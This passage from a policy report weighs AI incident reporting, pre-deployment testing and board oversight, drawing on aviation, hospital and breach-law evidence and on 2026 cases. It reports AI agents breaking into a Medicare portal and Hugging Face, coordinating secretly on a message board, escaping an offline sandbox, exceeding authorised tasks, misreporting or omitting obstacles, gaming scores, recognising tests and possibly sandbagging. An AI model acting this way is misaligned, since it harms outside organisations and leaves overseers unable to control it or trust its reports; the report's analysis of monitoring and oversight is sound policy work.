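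American railways tried to copy the system, also with NASA in charge. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it did little good. Promising confidentiality and choosing a trusted administrator were evidently not enough to get most companies to take part.

AI developers may be closer to the railways than to the airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. Harms from general-purpose AI also occur in many industries at once. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a competitor could often guess which one had the accident, whereas thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake.

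### Hospitals

Near misses are worth recording because a hospital that studied only its serious incidents would have very few to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm.

Hospital staff fail to report many incidents. Sari and colleagues (BMJ, 2007) had reviewers read the notes of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital and compared their findings with the staff's incident reports. The two sources together contained 324 incidents, and staff had reported only 54 (17%) of them. Patients were harmed in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system detected only six of these. A manager who relied on the reports alone would have thought the hospital far safer than it was.

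More reports don't necessarily help, because somebody has to investigate them. The safety researcher Carl Macrae argued in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2016 that health services collect too many reports and do too little with them. A nurse who reports the same faulty pump three times and hears nothing back probably won't report it again.

None of this shows how often AI systems come close to disaster. A nurse can recognise a wrong dose, but an engineer may not recognise an early sign that a model is acting against its developer's intentions. The hospital ratios also come from familiar, frequent accidents. A developer might record thousands of harmless near misses and still lose control of a system in a way that resembled none of them. Incident reports are therefore likely to be more useful for frequent misuse and accidents than for an unprecedented loss of control.

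### When companies have to report

The best numerical evidence that incident reporting reduces harm comes from computer security. Kesari (2023), as described by Wei and Heim, studied state laws that require companies to report cyber incidents to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care with data.

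Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. So the definition of an incident can matter about as much as the duty to report it.

These results support compulsory reports more than voluntary ones, but they concern a common crime with many identifiable victims. An attorney general knows roughly what to do with a report of stolen card numbers, but officials have no equally familiar response to a report that a model has deceived its testers. Complaints are also only a proxy for actual losses.

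### What reporting costs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, argues that reporting costs relatively little because companies pay only when something goes wrong, and officials can require less paperwork for minor events. This is a fair account of the cost of filing reports, but it leaves out the cost of detecting incidents, which companies have to pay all year.

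The nearest official cost estimate is for reports of cyber incidents rather than AI incidents. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA expected the rule to affect about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over eleven years, costing industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion, or about $12,000 a report. Nearly half of that cost falls on the government, so a law that requires reports without paying for staff to handle them leaves much of the cost uncovered.

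An AI incident report would probably cost more, since specialists might need weeks to trace why a model acted as it did. Even at ten times CISA's average cost to industry per report, a developer that filed twenty reports a year would spend only about $1.3 million. CISA's estimate covers administrative work but not the lawsuits that might follow a report.

Storing an internal log costs much less than searching it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer keeps the records of a billion agent runs at 100 kilobytes each. Storing those 100 terabytes would cost about $2,000 a month at $20 a terabyte. If an automated monitor costs a tenth of a cent per run, checking them all would cost $1 million. If it flags one run in 100,000, staff would have 10,000 alarms to review, of which perhaps ten would be serious. At 15 minutes per alarm, the review would take 2,500 hours.

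Logs of customers' conversations threaten privacy because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. A developer can limit the risk by deleting ordinary records after a few weeks, keeping only flagged ones for longer, and restricting who can open the logs. Logging the developer's own internal agents is a sensible place to begin, because it raises fewer privacy problems and those agents may have fewer safeguards than public products.

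### How reporting can backfire

Fear of lawsuits may do the most damage, because it can affect internal logs as well as external reports. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies deliberately keep less documentation when they expect it to end up in court. A reporting law could therefore leave a developer with worse records than before. One remedy is to stop plaintiffs from obtaining the reports. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if they had this protection. But complete protection would let a company keep evidence out of court by reporting it, which would hurt people whom a system has harmed. A narrower rule could protect the report while leaving the underlying facts and records available to the courts.

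Vague reporting rules give companies room to withhold information. When American road safety officials were unclear about which documents on defects they wanted, car manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the fault the officials had identified. A list of reportable events, such as any unauthorised entry into an outside computer, leaves less room for dispute. But a list will miss some new kinds of incident, so a government that uses one also needs a voluntary channel for reporting everything else.

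Asking for reports of everything can overload the people who review them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers launched in 2020, had within two years built up a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed sorting them into tiers, with editors filing a possible future harm as an "issue" and grouping repeated harms from the same system and cause as "variants" of one incident. A government office could sort its reports in a similar way and investigate only the serious or surprising ones. It could also accept one form for several agencies, to avoid repeating the situation in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

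Security details need different handling from the rest of an incident report. If a developer publishes the exact prompt that made its model write an attack program, others can use it before anyone fixes the problem. Wei and Heim note that engineers can often patch a security hole, while a fault in a model's behaviour may be harder to remove, so waiting for a fix before publishing could mean waiting indefinitely. A confidential report can include the details and go out immediately, but it gives attackers a reason to steal the authority's files.

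### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

The main laws set very different reporting deadlines, but each deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, not when it happens.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
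| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

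Reports under California's statute go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most near misses fall outside it. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

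According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, while reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities. California's incident reporting law was also in force by May 2026, although the paper says that no jurisdiction outside the EU required AI-specific incident reports at that time. Wei and Heim also list requirements in China and South Korea.

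Nobody outside government can yet say how many reports these laws have produced or whether any of them prevented harm. California's office doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If the first summary contains very few incidents, that could mean frontier models are fairly safe, the definition of an incident is too narrow, or companies aren't looking for them.

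### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament.

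The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server for Medicare's statistics portal. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

The incident happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which led OpenAI to search back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It had documented the June incident by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI had meant to send a detailed account once its investigation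 was complete, and has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, about 55 passed before OpenAI documented the incident and 29 passed afterwards. The next table uses these figures to estimate what a deadline or a prompt alarm would have changed. The estimates assume that the company would meet a deadline on the last permitted day, and that without one it would still take 29 days to send the email.

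| Change | OpenAI notices | Australia hears | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 12 August | 10 September | None |
| 15-day deadline | 12 August | 27 August | 14 days |
| 72-hour deadline | 12 August | 15 August | 26 days |
| Same-day alarm, no deadline | 18 June | 17 July | 55 days |
| Same-day alarm and 72-hour deadline | 18 June | 21 June | 81 days |

An alarm would have saved more time than either deadline. OpenAI evidently had the raw records, since it later found the break-in by searching them, but nobody flagged this run at the time. A same-day alarm could also have warned OpenAI, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents would break into other people's systems. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have acted on the warning, and a monitor checking billions of runs might have missed this one.

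A reporting deadline would have helped only if the law had covered the incident. California's law probably would not have, because nobody died or was injured and the break-in wasn't obviously a step towards catastrophe. The EU's voluntary code includes cyberattacks, so a report to the EU is more plausible, if officials thought this attack serious enough. But neither would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, which owned the vulnerable server.

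The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Information Age reports that staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems had also failed to detect the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A contact point staffed at all hours would help with these problems in a way that a deadline for AI companies would not.

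The direct harm seems to have been small, and Albanese later called the hack minor. An earlier report would mainly have helped close the hole before someone worse found it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, 72 hours is a long time to wait. Wei and Heim suggest reporting serious incidents in phases, with a brief notice soon after discovery and the details later. In this case, the first notice needed little more than the page's address and a description of the flaw.

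In November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", though news reports described the government's acceptance as a decision to make reporting compulsory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation contains no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It also plans penalties, with some protection for companies that report on time, which might reduce the conflict between learning and punishment.

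OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that they currently choose whether to notify. Their support for a legal duty may change once they see the definitions and the fines.

### The five questions for each version

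| Question | Internal log | Confidential report | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | Raw records that nobody searches | Notice at the developer's discretion | News stories and volunteer databases |
| In which futures does it lose, and how much? | Slow progress, by the cost of monitoring, if it finds little | Slow progress, by the cost of paperwork that officials can't use | Misuse, perhaps heavily, if attackers learn from it |
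| What does it cost in full? | Mainly staff to check alarms, plus privacy and legal exposure | Perhaps $12,000 a report or several times that, plus legal exposure | Legal review, lawsuits and lost customers |
| What side effects has it? | False reassurance; staff who avoid writing things down | Thinner internal records; a store of secrets worth stealing | Copycat attacks; deliberately vague reports |
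| Can it be undone, and what else could the effort buy? | Easily; the same staff could test models | Mostly; the same officials could inspect developers | No; developers could warn affected organisations privately |

An internal log comes closest to being a no-regret practice when it covers agents that can act on outside computers. Even a developer that expects slow progress would want to know that its agent had broken into a government server. The case for logging every customer's conversations is weaker because the privacy risk is much larger. In the loss-of-control future, a log is useful only if the AI system can't alter it, so the developer has to store it where its agents can't access it.

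Confidential reports on serious incidents are probably low-regret. If each report costs $120,000, ten times CISA's average cost per report, the system breaks even when one report in a hundred prevents $12 million of damage. That seems achievable for break-ins and dangerous misuse, but much less achievable if companies have to report every rude or mistaken answer. Preventing damage also depends on officials reading the reports and being able to reach whoever is at risk. In Australia, this took officials longer than the 72 hours that a reporting deadline would have given the developer.

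Detailed public incident reports cannot safely be called no-regret or low-regret, because a single report could help an attacker and could not be taken back. Publishing the number and type of incidents each year, or publishing details once a fix is in place, carries much less risk. A government can start with these and ask for more later if researchers show that they need it.

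## Pre-deployment testing

Pre-deployment testing lets a developer find problems before customers can use a model, while it can still fix, delay or drop the model. Cheap tests of a developer's own product are close to no-regret, because they also catch faults that would annoy customers. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to judge because they carry risks. In 2026, some AI agents broke into real organisations during testing. A good result can also make a developer less careful than it should be.

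### What developers test

Developers test a model's abilities, its safeguards and its behaviour. Ability tests measure what the model could do for someone trying to cause harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. These policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve set thresholds at which an ability requires new precautions. OpenAI's policy, for example, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

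Testers who want to know the limits of a model's ability usually have to switch off its safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of an OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With only the outer layer of safeguards off, the model was right on about 61% of the questions it answered on a hard virology exam, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. An exam measures knowledge rather than laboratory skill, so the score doesn't show that a novice with the model could make a virus.

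Safeguard tests put the protections back and check whether they work. A model often has two layers of protection. Training teaches the model to refuse, and separate programs called classifiers scan conversations and block dangerous ones. The layers are worth testing one at a time, because a classifier that blocks every dangerous conversation can hide that the model would have helped.

Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several checks, including whether an agent gets round an explicit denial of permission, exposes private data or hides an obstacle that stopped it finishing a job. OpenAI also has models continue real past conversations, and it runs "auditor" agents that keep adjusting a situation to provoke misbehaviour. The company concedes that it can't test every situation, so all of these tests are proxies.

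### Who does the testing, and what can follow

The developer's own staff know the model best and can test it throughout training, but they work for a company that wants to release it. A hired evaluator can choose its own methods but depends on the developer for access. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't need the developer's business, but it may also need the developer's cooperation. Testers of all three kinds examined GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, lists SecureBio, Sequitur Research, Irregular and AISI among the outside testers.

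Four of OpenAI's decisions show how much the response to a test can vary.

| Model | What testers had found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | High-risk areas still needed review | Postponed the release |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities | Tested more, tightened internal security and limited access to those abilities |
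| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception than in its predecessor, and work beyond its authorised tasks | Dropped the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, October 2026 | With classifiers off, one version rarely refused a dangerous kind of request | Repaired the refusals, then released it |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it later. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Testing before release therefore matters more for such a model than for one that runs only on its developer's own computers.

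OpenAI acted on GPT-6 Astra without waiting for proof of danger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements because it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk.

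The repair to GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of outsiders improving a product. SecureBio got access on 26 October and asked the model to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and an updated version refused 100%. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so ordinary customers were probably never exposed to the fault. But people sometimes trick classifiers, and developers switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals still matter.

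### The release OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal*'s report did not name. It sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and did not always report accurately what it had done.

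The model's greater persistence may have made these faults worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Customers want an agent that keeps working past obstacles, but those obstacles can include rules it should follow. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

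OpenAI gave up its launch a day before its annual developer conference, where a new flagship would have been very welcome. This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a release even when the timing is bad for the company.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the test prevented harm. The public never used the model, so nobody can count the accidents it would have caused. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. A few days earlier it had disclosed that an agent in training had reached the internet from a supposedly offline system, and another embarrassment could have damaged the company. The test results might have been enough to decide the matter alone, or they might have settled a decision that was already close.

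The next release makes OpenAI's standard for releasing a model harder to interpret. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, on 17 November, the day it released the model. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most behaviour tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1. Perhaps the problem was milder this time, or OpenAI thought that improvements elsewhere made up for it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

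The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have mattered even if AI never becomes very dangerous. For example, an accountant will want a refund if her AI assistant falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet. Tests for this sort of fault therefore have some benefit even if AI progress is slow, while the most exotic safety tests would have almost none.

### What testing costs

Few public figures show what testing costs, so the available numbers are mostly about time and volume. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, enough staff and computing power, and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards. SecureBio first got access 16 business days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and it got the updated launch candidates only seven business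 days before. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

If ten outside specialists each charged $2,000 a day for 20 days, and the developer ran 54,000 test tasks at $5 of computing each, the specialists would cost $400,000 and the computing $270,000, for a total of $670,000. These prices are invented, and a serious laboratory study could cost far more. But even ten times this total, $6.7 million, would be a small expense for a large frontier developer unless the tests also delayed the release.

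The cost of a delay depends on how much the new model would have earned and on what rivals do in the meantime. Let *R* be the developer's annual revenue, *g* the fraction by which the new model would raise it, and *w* the delay in weeks. Let *s* be the share of revenue that customers take to rivals because of the delay, and *T* the number of years they stay away. The developer then loses about

*R* × *g* × *w*/52 + *R* × *s* × *T*

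The revenues in the table are assumptions. The table also assumes a two-week delay, a model that would raise revenue by 10%, and, in the right-hand column, a rival that takes 1% of revenue for one year.

| Annual revenue | Rivals release nothing | A rival takes 1% for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.8 million | $13.8 million |
| $50 billion | $192 million | $692 million |

For the larger developer, most of the loss in the right-hand column comes from the rival. That is a realistic worry. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release timelines because of their safety choices, just as both prepared for stock market listings. (The table shows lost revenue. Lost profit would be lower, because serving fewer customers also costs less.)

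The no-regret test counts costs to society, so losing customers to a rival matters much less. Customers who switch still get an AI model, and the $500 million they take with them becomes another company's income. The postponed improvement is a real loss, though, and it could exceed $192 million, because people usually value a product at more than they pay for it. If they value it at twice the price, a two-week delay costs society $384 million. If the delay lets testers prevent one serious accident in every fifty releases, that accident would have to do about $19 billion of damage to justify the delays. An accident could easily do that much damage in the loss-of-control future, but probably not if progress is slow.

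Developers can avoid much of this delay by testing while they finish the product. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings four days after it got access, and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards a week after that. The 20 days in the EU's code can therefore add fewer than 20 days to the schedule, provided the model doesn't change so much that the early results no longer apply.

A failed test delays a release longer than a passed one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 arrived nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. Since GPT-6.1 was due sometime in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. That delay counts against testing only if the test was wrong. If GPT-6.1 really was unfit for use, its fault caused the delay and the test only revealed it.

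AI may make some of this cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) expects AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, including parts of testing. But it notes that automation may do little to reduce the cost of a rule that makes a developer wait several months, or the cost of diverting engineers from other work. In the example, automation would therefore reduce the $670,000 before it reduced the $192 million.

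### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing a model for dangerous abilities carries a risk that ordinary product testing does not. Testers want to see the most harmful thing the model can do, so they remove its safeguards and give it a difficult goal. If the test environment has a containment flaw, a model that finds it may be more dangerous than any the company sells.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of OpenAI agents' cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without OpenAI's staff knowing. METR, which investigated in August, counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public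 products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous during the test than it would have been in public use.

Other testers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). LawAI notes that by late August, Meta and AISI had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions the researchers had not authorised. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project.

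Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs, but this figure doesn't show how often they misbehave in ordinary work. The runs were cybersecurity trials, and AISI found that it had made some tasks very hard to complete as intended, or impossible to complete at all. Some agents then looked for another way. Testers could reduce this risk by checking beforehand that each task has a permitted solution, but they would then learn less about what agents do when they are stuck, which seems to be when they start misbehaving.

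OpenAI's main response was closer monitoring. Fortune reports that it had previously closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". Under the new system, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got onto the internet and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. Assuming the target applied to that run, the alert was on time but staff took too long to respond.

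Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later cut off internet access for its most capable models before it resumed training them. This is the simplest form of containment, and it is sensible for the riskiest tests too, but it makes those tests less like the conditions in which customers will use the model.

### What a pass is worth

An agent in a sealed test needs imitation websites, files and colleagues. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies in such material, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to weigh the harm that a test on the live internet could do to strangers against the greater chance that a model will recognise a sealed test.

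Test recognition matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects it was also "sandbagging", or doing worse than it could, on tests of dangerous biology, because the results from outside testers were so uneven. Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Sandbagging would explain the difference, but so would the simpler fact that the two organisations used different tests.

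Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. If these results hold generally, behaviour tests may be decent for comparing two models but poor for estimating how often either will misbehave.

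A short calculation with invented figures shows how recognition weakens a pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

Now suppose that most dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, so the test catches only 30% of them. A model that passes then has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, only a little lower than before the test. A developer that still relied on the earlier estimate of 2.3% might give the model access to systems that it should not have.

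Even good tests can give conflicting results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of a public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But in a simulation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

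Both results could be correct. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour that caused the July attack without fixing a related one. Or the newer model may have been able to finish attacks that the older one would have failed to complete, since the number of completed attacks depends on a model's skill as well as its tendency to attack. Either way, anyone who saw only the 0% result would have been far too confident in the model.

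### The five questions for four versions

| Question | Light internal tests | Contained high-risk tests | Outside tests | No release without an official pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | Ordinary product checks | Guessing from earlier models | The developer's tests alone | The developer's own decision |
| In which futures does it lose, and how much? | Slow progress at most, by some staff time | Slow progress, by its full cost; any future in which an agent escapes, perhaps heavily | Slow progress, by fees and any delay | Slow progress, heavily, if useful models have to wait |
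| What does it cost in full? | Staff and computing | Secure systems, constant monitoring and specialists | Fees, access and perhaps 20 business days | All of these for every developer, plus a regulator |
| What side effects has it? | False assurance | Harm to outsiders; an unprotected model that thieves could steal | More people with sensitive access; evaluators who want repeat business | Models trained to pass; an excuse after an accident |
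| Can it be undone, and what else could the effort buy? | Easily; the same staff could fix known faults | The test can stop, but an escape can't be reversed; the money could buy better security | Easily; the same experts could examine internal use | Slowly, by changing the law; officials could investigate incidents |

Light internal tests come closest to being no-regret. They don't need a dangerous target or internet access, and they catch faults that customers would notice. However, the developer has to avoid treating a pass as proof of safety.

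High-risk tests are low-regret only if the containment works. Suppose such a test gains society $5 million on average in the slow future, before counting escapes, because it exposes some ordinary security holes. If an escape would do $500 million of damage, a 1% chance of one cancels the gain. Unauthorised actions of some kind were evidently more likely than that in AISI's trials, though most of them presumably did far less damage. A developer that can't watch its agents closely enough to stop one quickly should probably fix that before running the test.

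Outside tests also look low-regret when they run alongside the developer's remaining work. SecureBio's finding about refusals is only one case, but it is persuasive because OpenAI changed the model within days and SecureBio could repeat the test to see whether the change had worked. The main condition is early access, because an evaluator who first sees the model a week before release can find a problem only when it is hardest to fix.

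### Should the law require a pass?

Neither California nor the EU currently requires routine official approval before each release, though both have moved towards requiring tests. Developers that sign the EU's code agree to have independent evaluators examine each new frontier model, unless it counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. According to an article posted by the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, the EU gained powers in August 2026 to inspect models before release and restrict their access to the market. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risk, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion in revenue saves $192 million by skipping a two-week delay, so the fine alone would hardly deter it.

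The first argument for making a pass compulsory is competition. A careful developer that waits alone can lose customers to a careless one, but if every developer has to wait, that loss largely disappears. The people a model might harm also have no say in a company's private decision to release it. And voluntary practice varies a great deal. Only nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a deployment. The startup Gray Swan independently tested released models and found that they gamed the scoring instead of doing the task in anywhere from 0.8% of cases (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash), according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Although gaming a score is not a catastrophe, a gap that wide suggests that customers can't assume all developers hold their models to similar standards.

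The first objection to a legally required pass mark is that regulators would need a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones, and the conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra suggest that nobody has one for agents' behaviour. A poor test with legal force could be worse than a poor voluntary one, because developers would train their models to pass it and cite the certificate in their defence after an accident. Governments are also short of experts, and if they fell behind on testing, the release of useful models would be delayed. Small companies would find the delay and the fixed costs harder to bear than large ones.

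LawAI suggests that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only once there is a cheap and accurate automated way to comply. In its example, a hypothetical ban on exporting certain models would take effect only once there is a test that costs at most $10,000 per model and has false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. This would protect small companies, and LawAI argues that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already do damage, and no test that cheap and accurate was available for their behaviour. LawAI also concedes that a government hostile to regulation could delay certifying that the test exists.

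A duty to test, and to let qualified outsiders test, is easier to defend than an automatic bar on release. Officials would keep the power to stop a model whose test results are alarming, without having to certify every other model as safe. The duty would have to begin before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own test, so a law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have stopped them.

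## Board risk oversight and outside audits

A developer can run good tests and then ignore the results, so someone has to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Large companies usually divide this work among a chief risk officer, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Banks where these people had real power took fewer dangerous risks before the 2008 financial crisis. But when Congress made large banks set up risk committees, the banks that didn't already have one became no safer. A committee or a yearly audit is therefore probably low-regret for a large AI developer that intends to act on the findings, but may be worth little to one that doesn't.

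### Who checks what

Suppose a developer's safety policy requires staff to pause an AI agent within an hour of a serious alarm. The engineers who run the agents must follow the rule, and the table shows what the others might do about it.

| Role | Usual job | With the one-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | A senior manager who measures the company's risks and can object to them | Decides which alarms count as serious, and complains if engineers are slow |
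| Internal audit | Employees who check other departments and can report to the board | Pull the records of 50 alarms and find that staff were late for 12 |
| Outside auditor | A hired firm that gives an opinion on whether controls work | Picks its own sample and repeats the check |
| Board risk committee | Directors, mostly from outside the company, who meet several times a year | Ask about the 12, and block riskier training until managers fix the problem |

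An outside evaluator who tests a model before release wouldn't find those 12 late responses, because they are faults in the company rather than the model. OpenAI had a late response on 20 September 2026, when an alarm sounded 15 minutes after an agent got onto the internet and staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. An auditor who sampled past alarms could find a pattern of such delays before one did much damage.

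The committee matters because everyone else in the company ultimately works for the chief executive, who is under pressure to release products. Directors can overrule her, but they know much less than she does about the company's work and depend on the people in the other three roles to inform them.

### Risk officers at American banks

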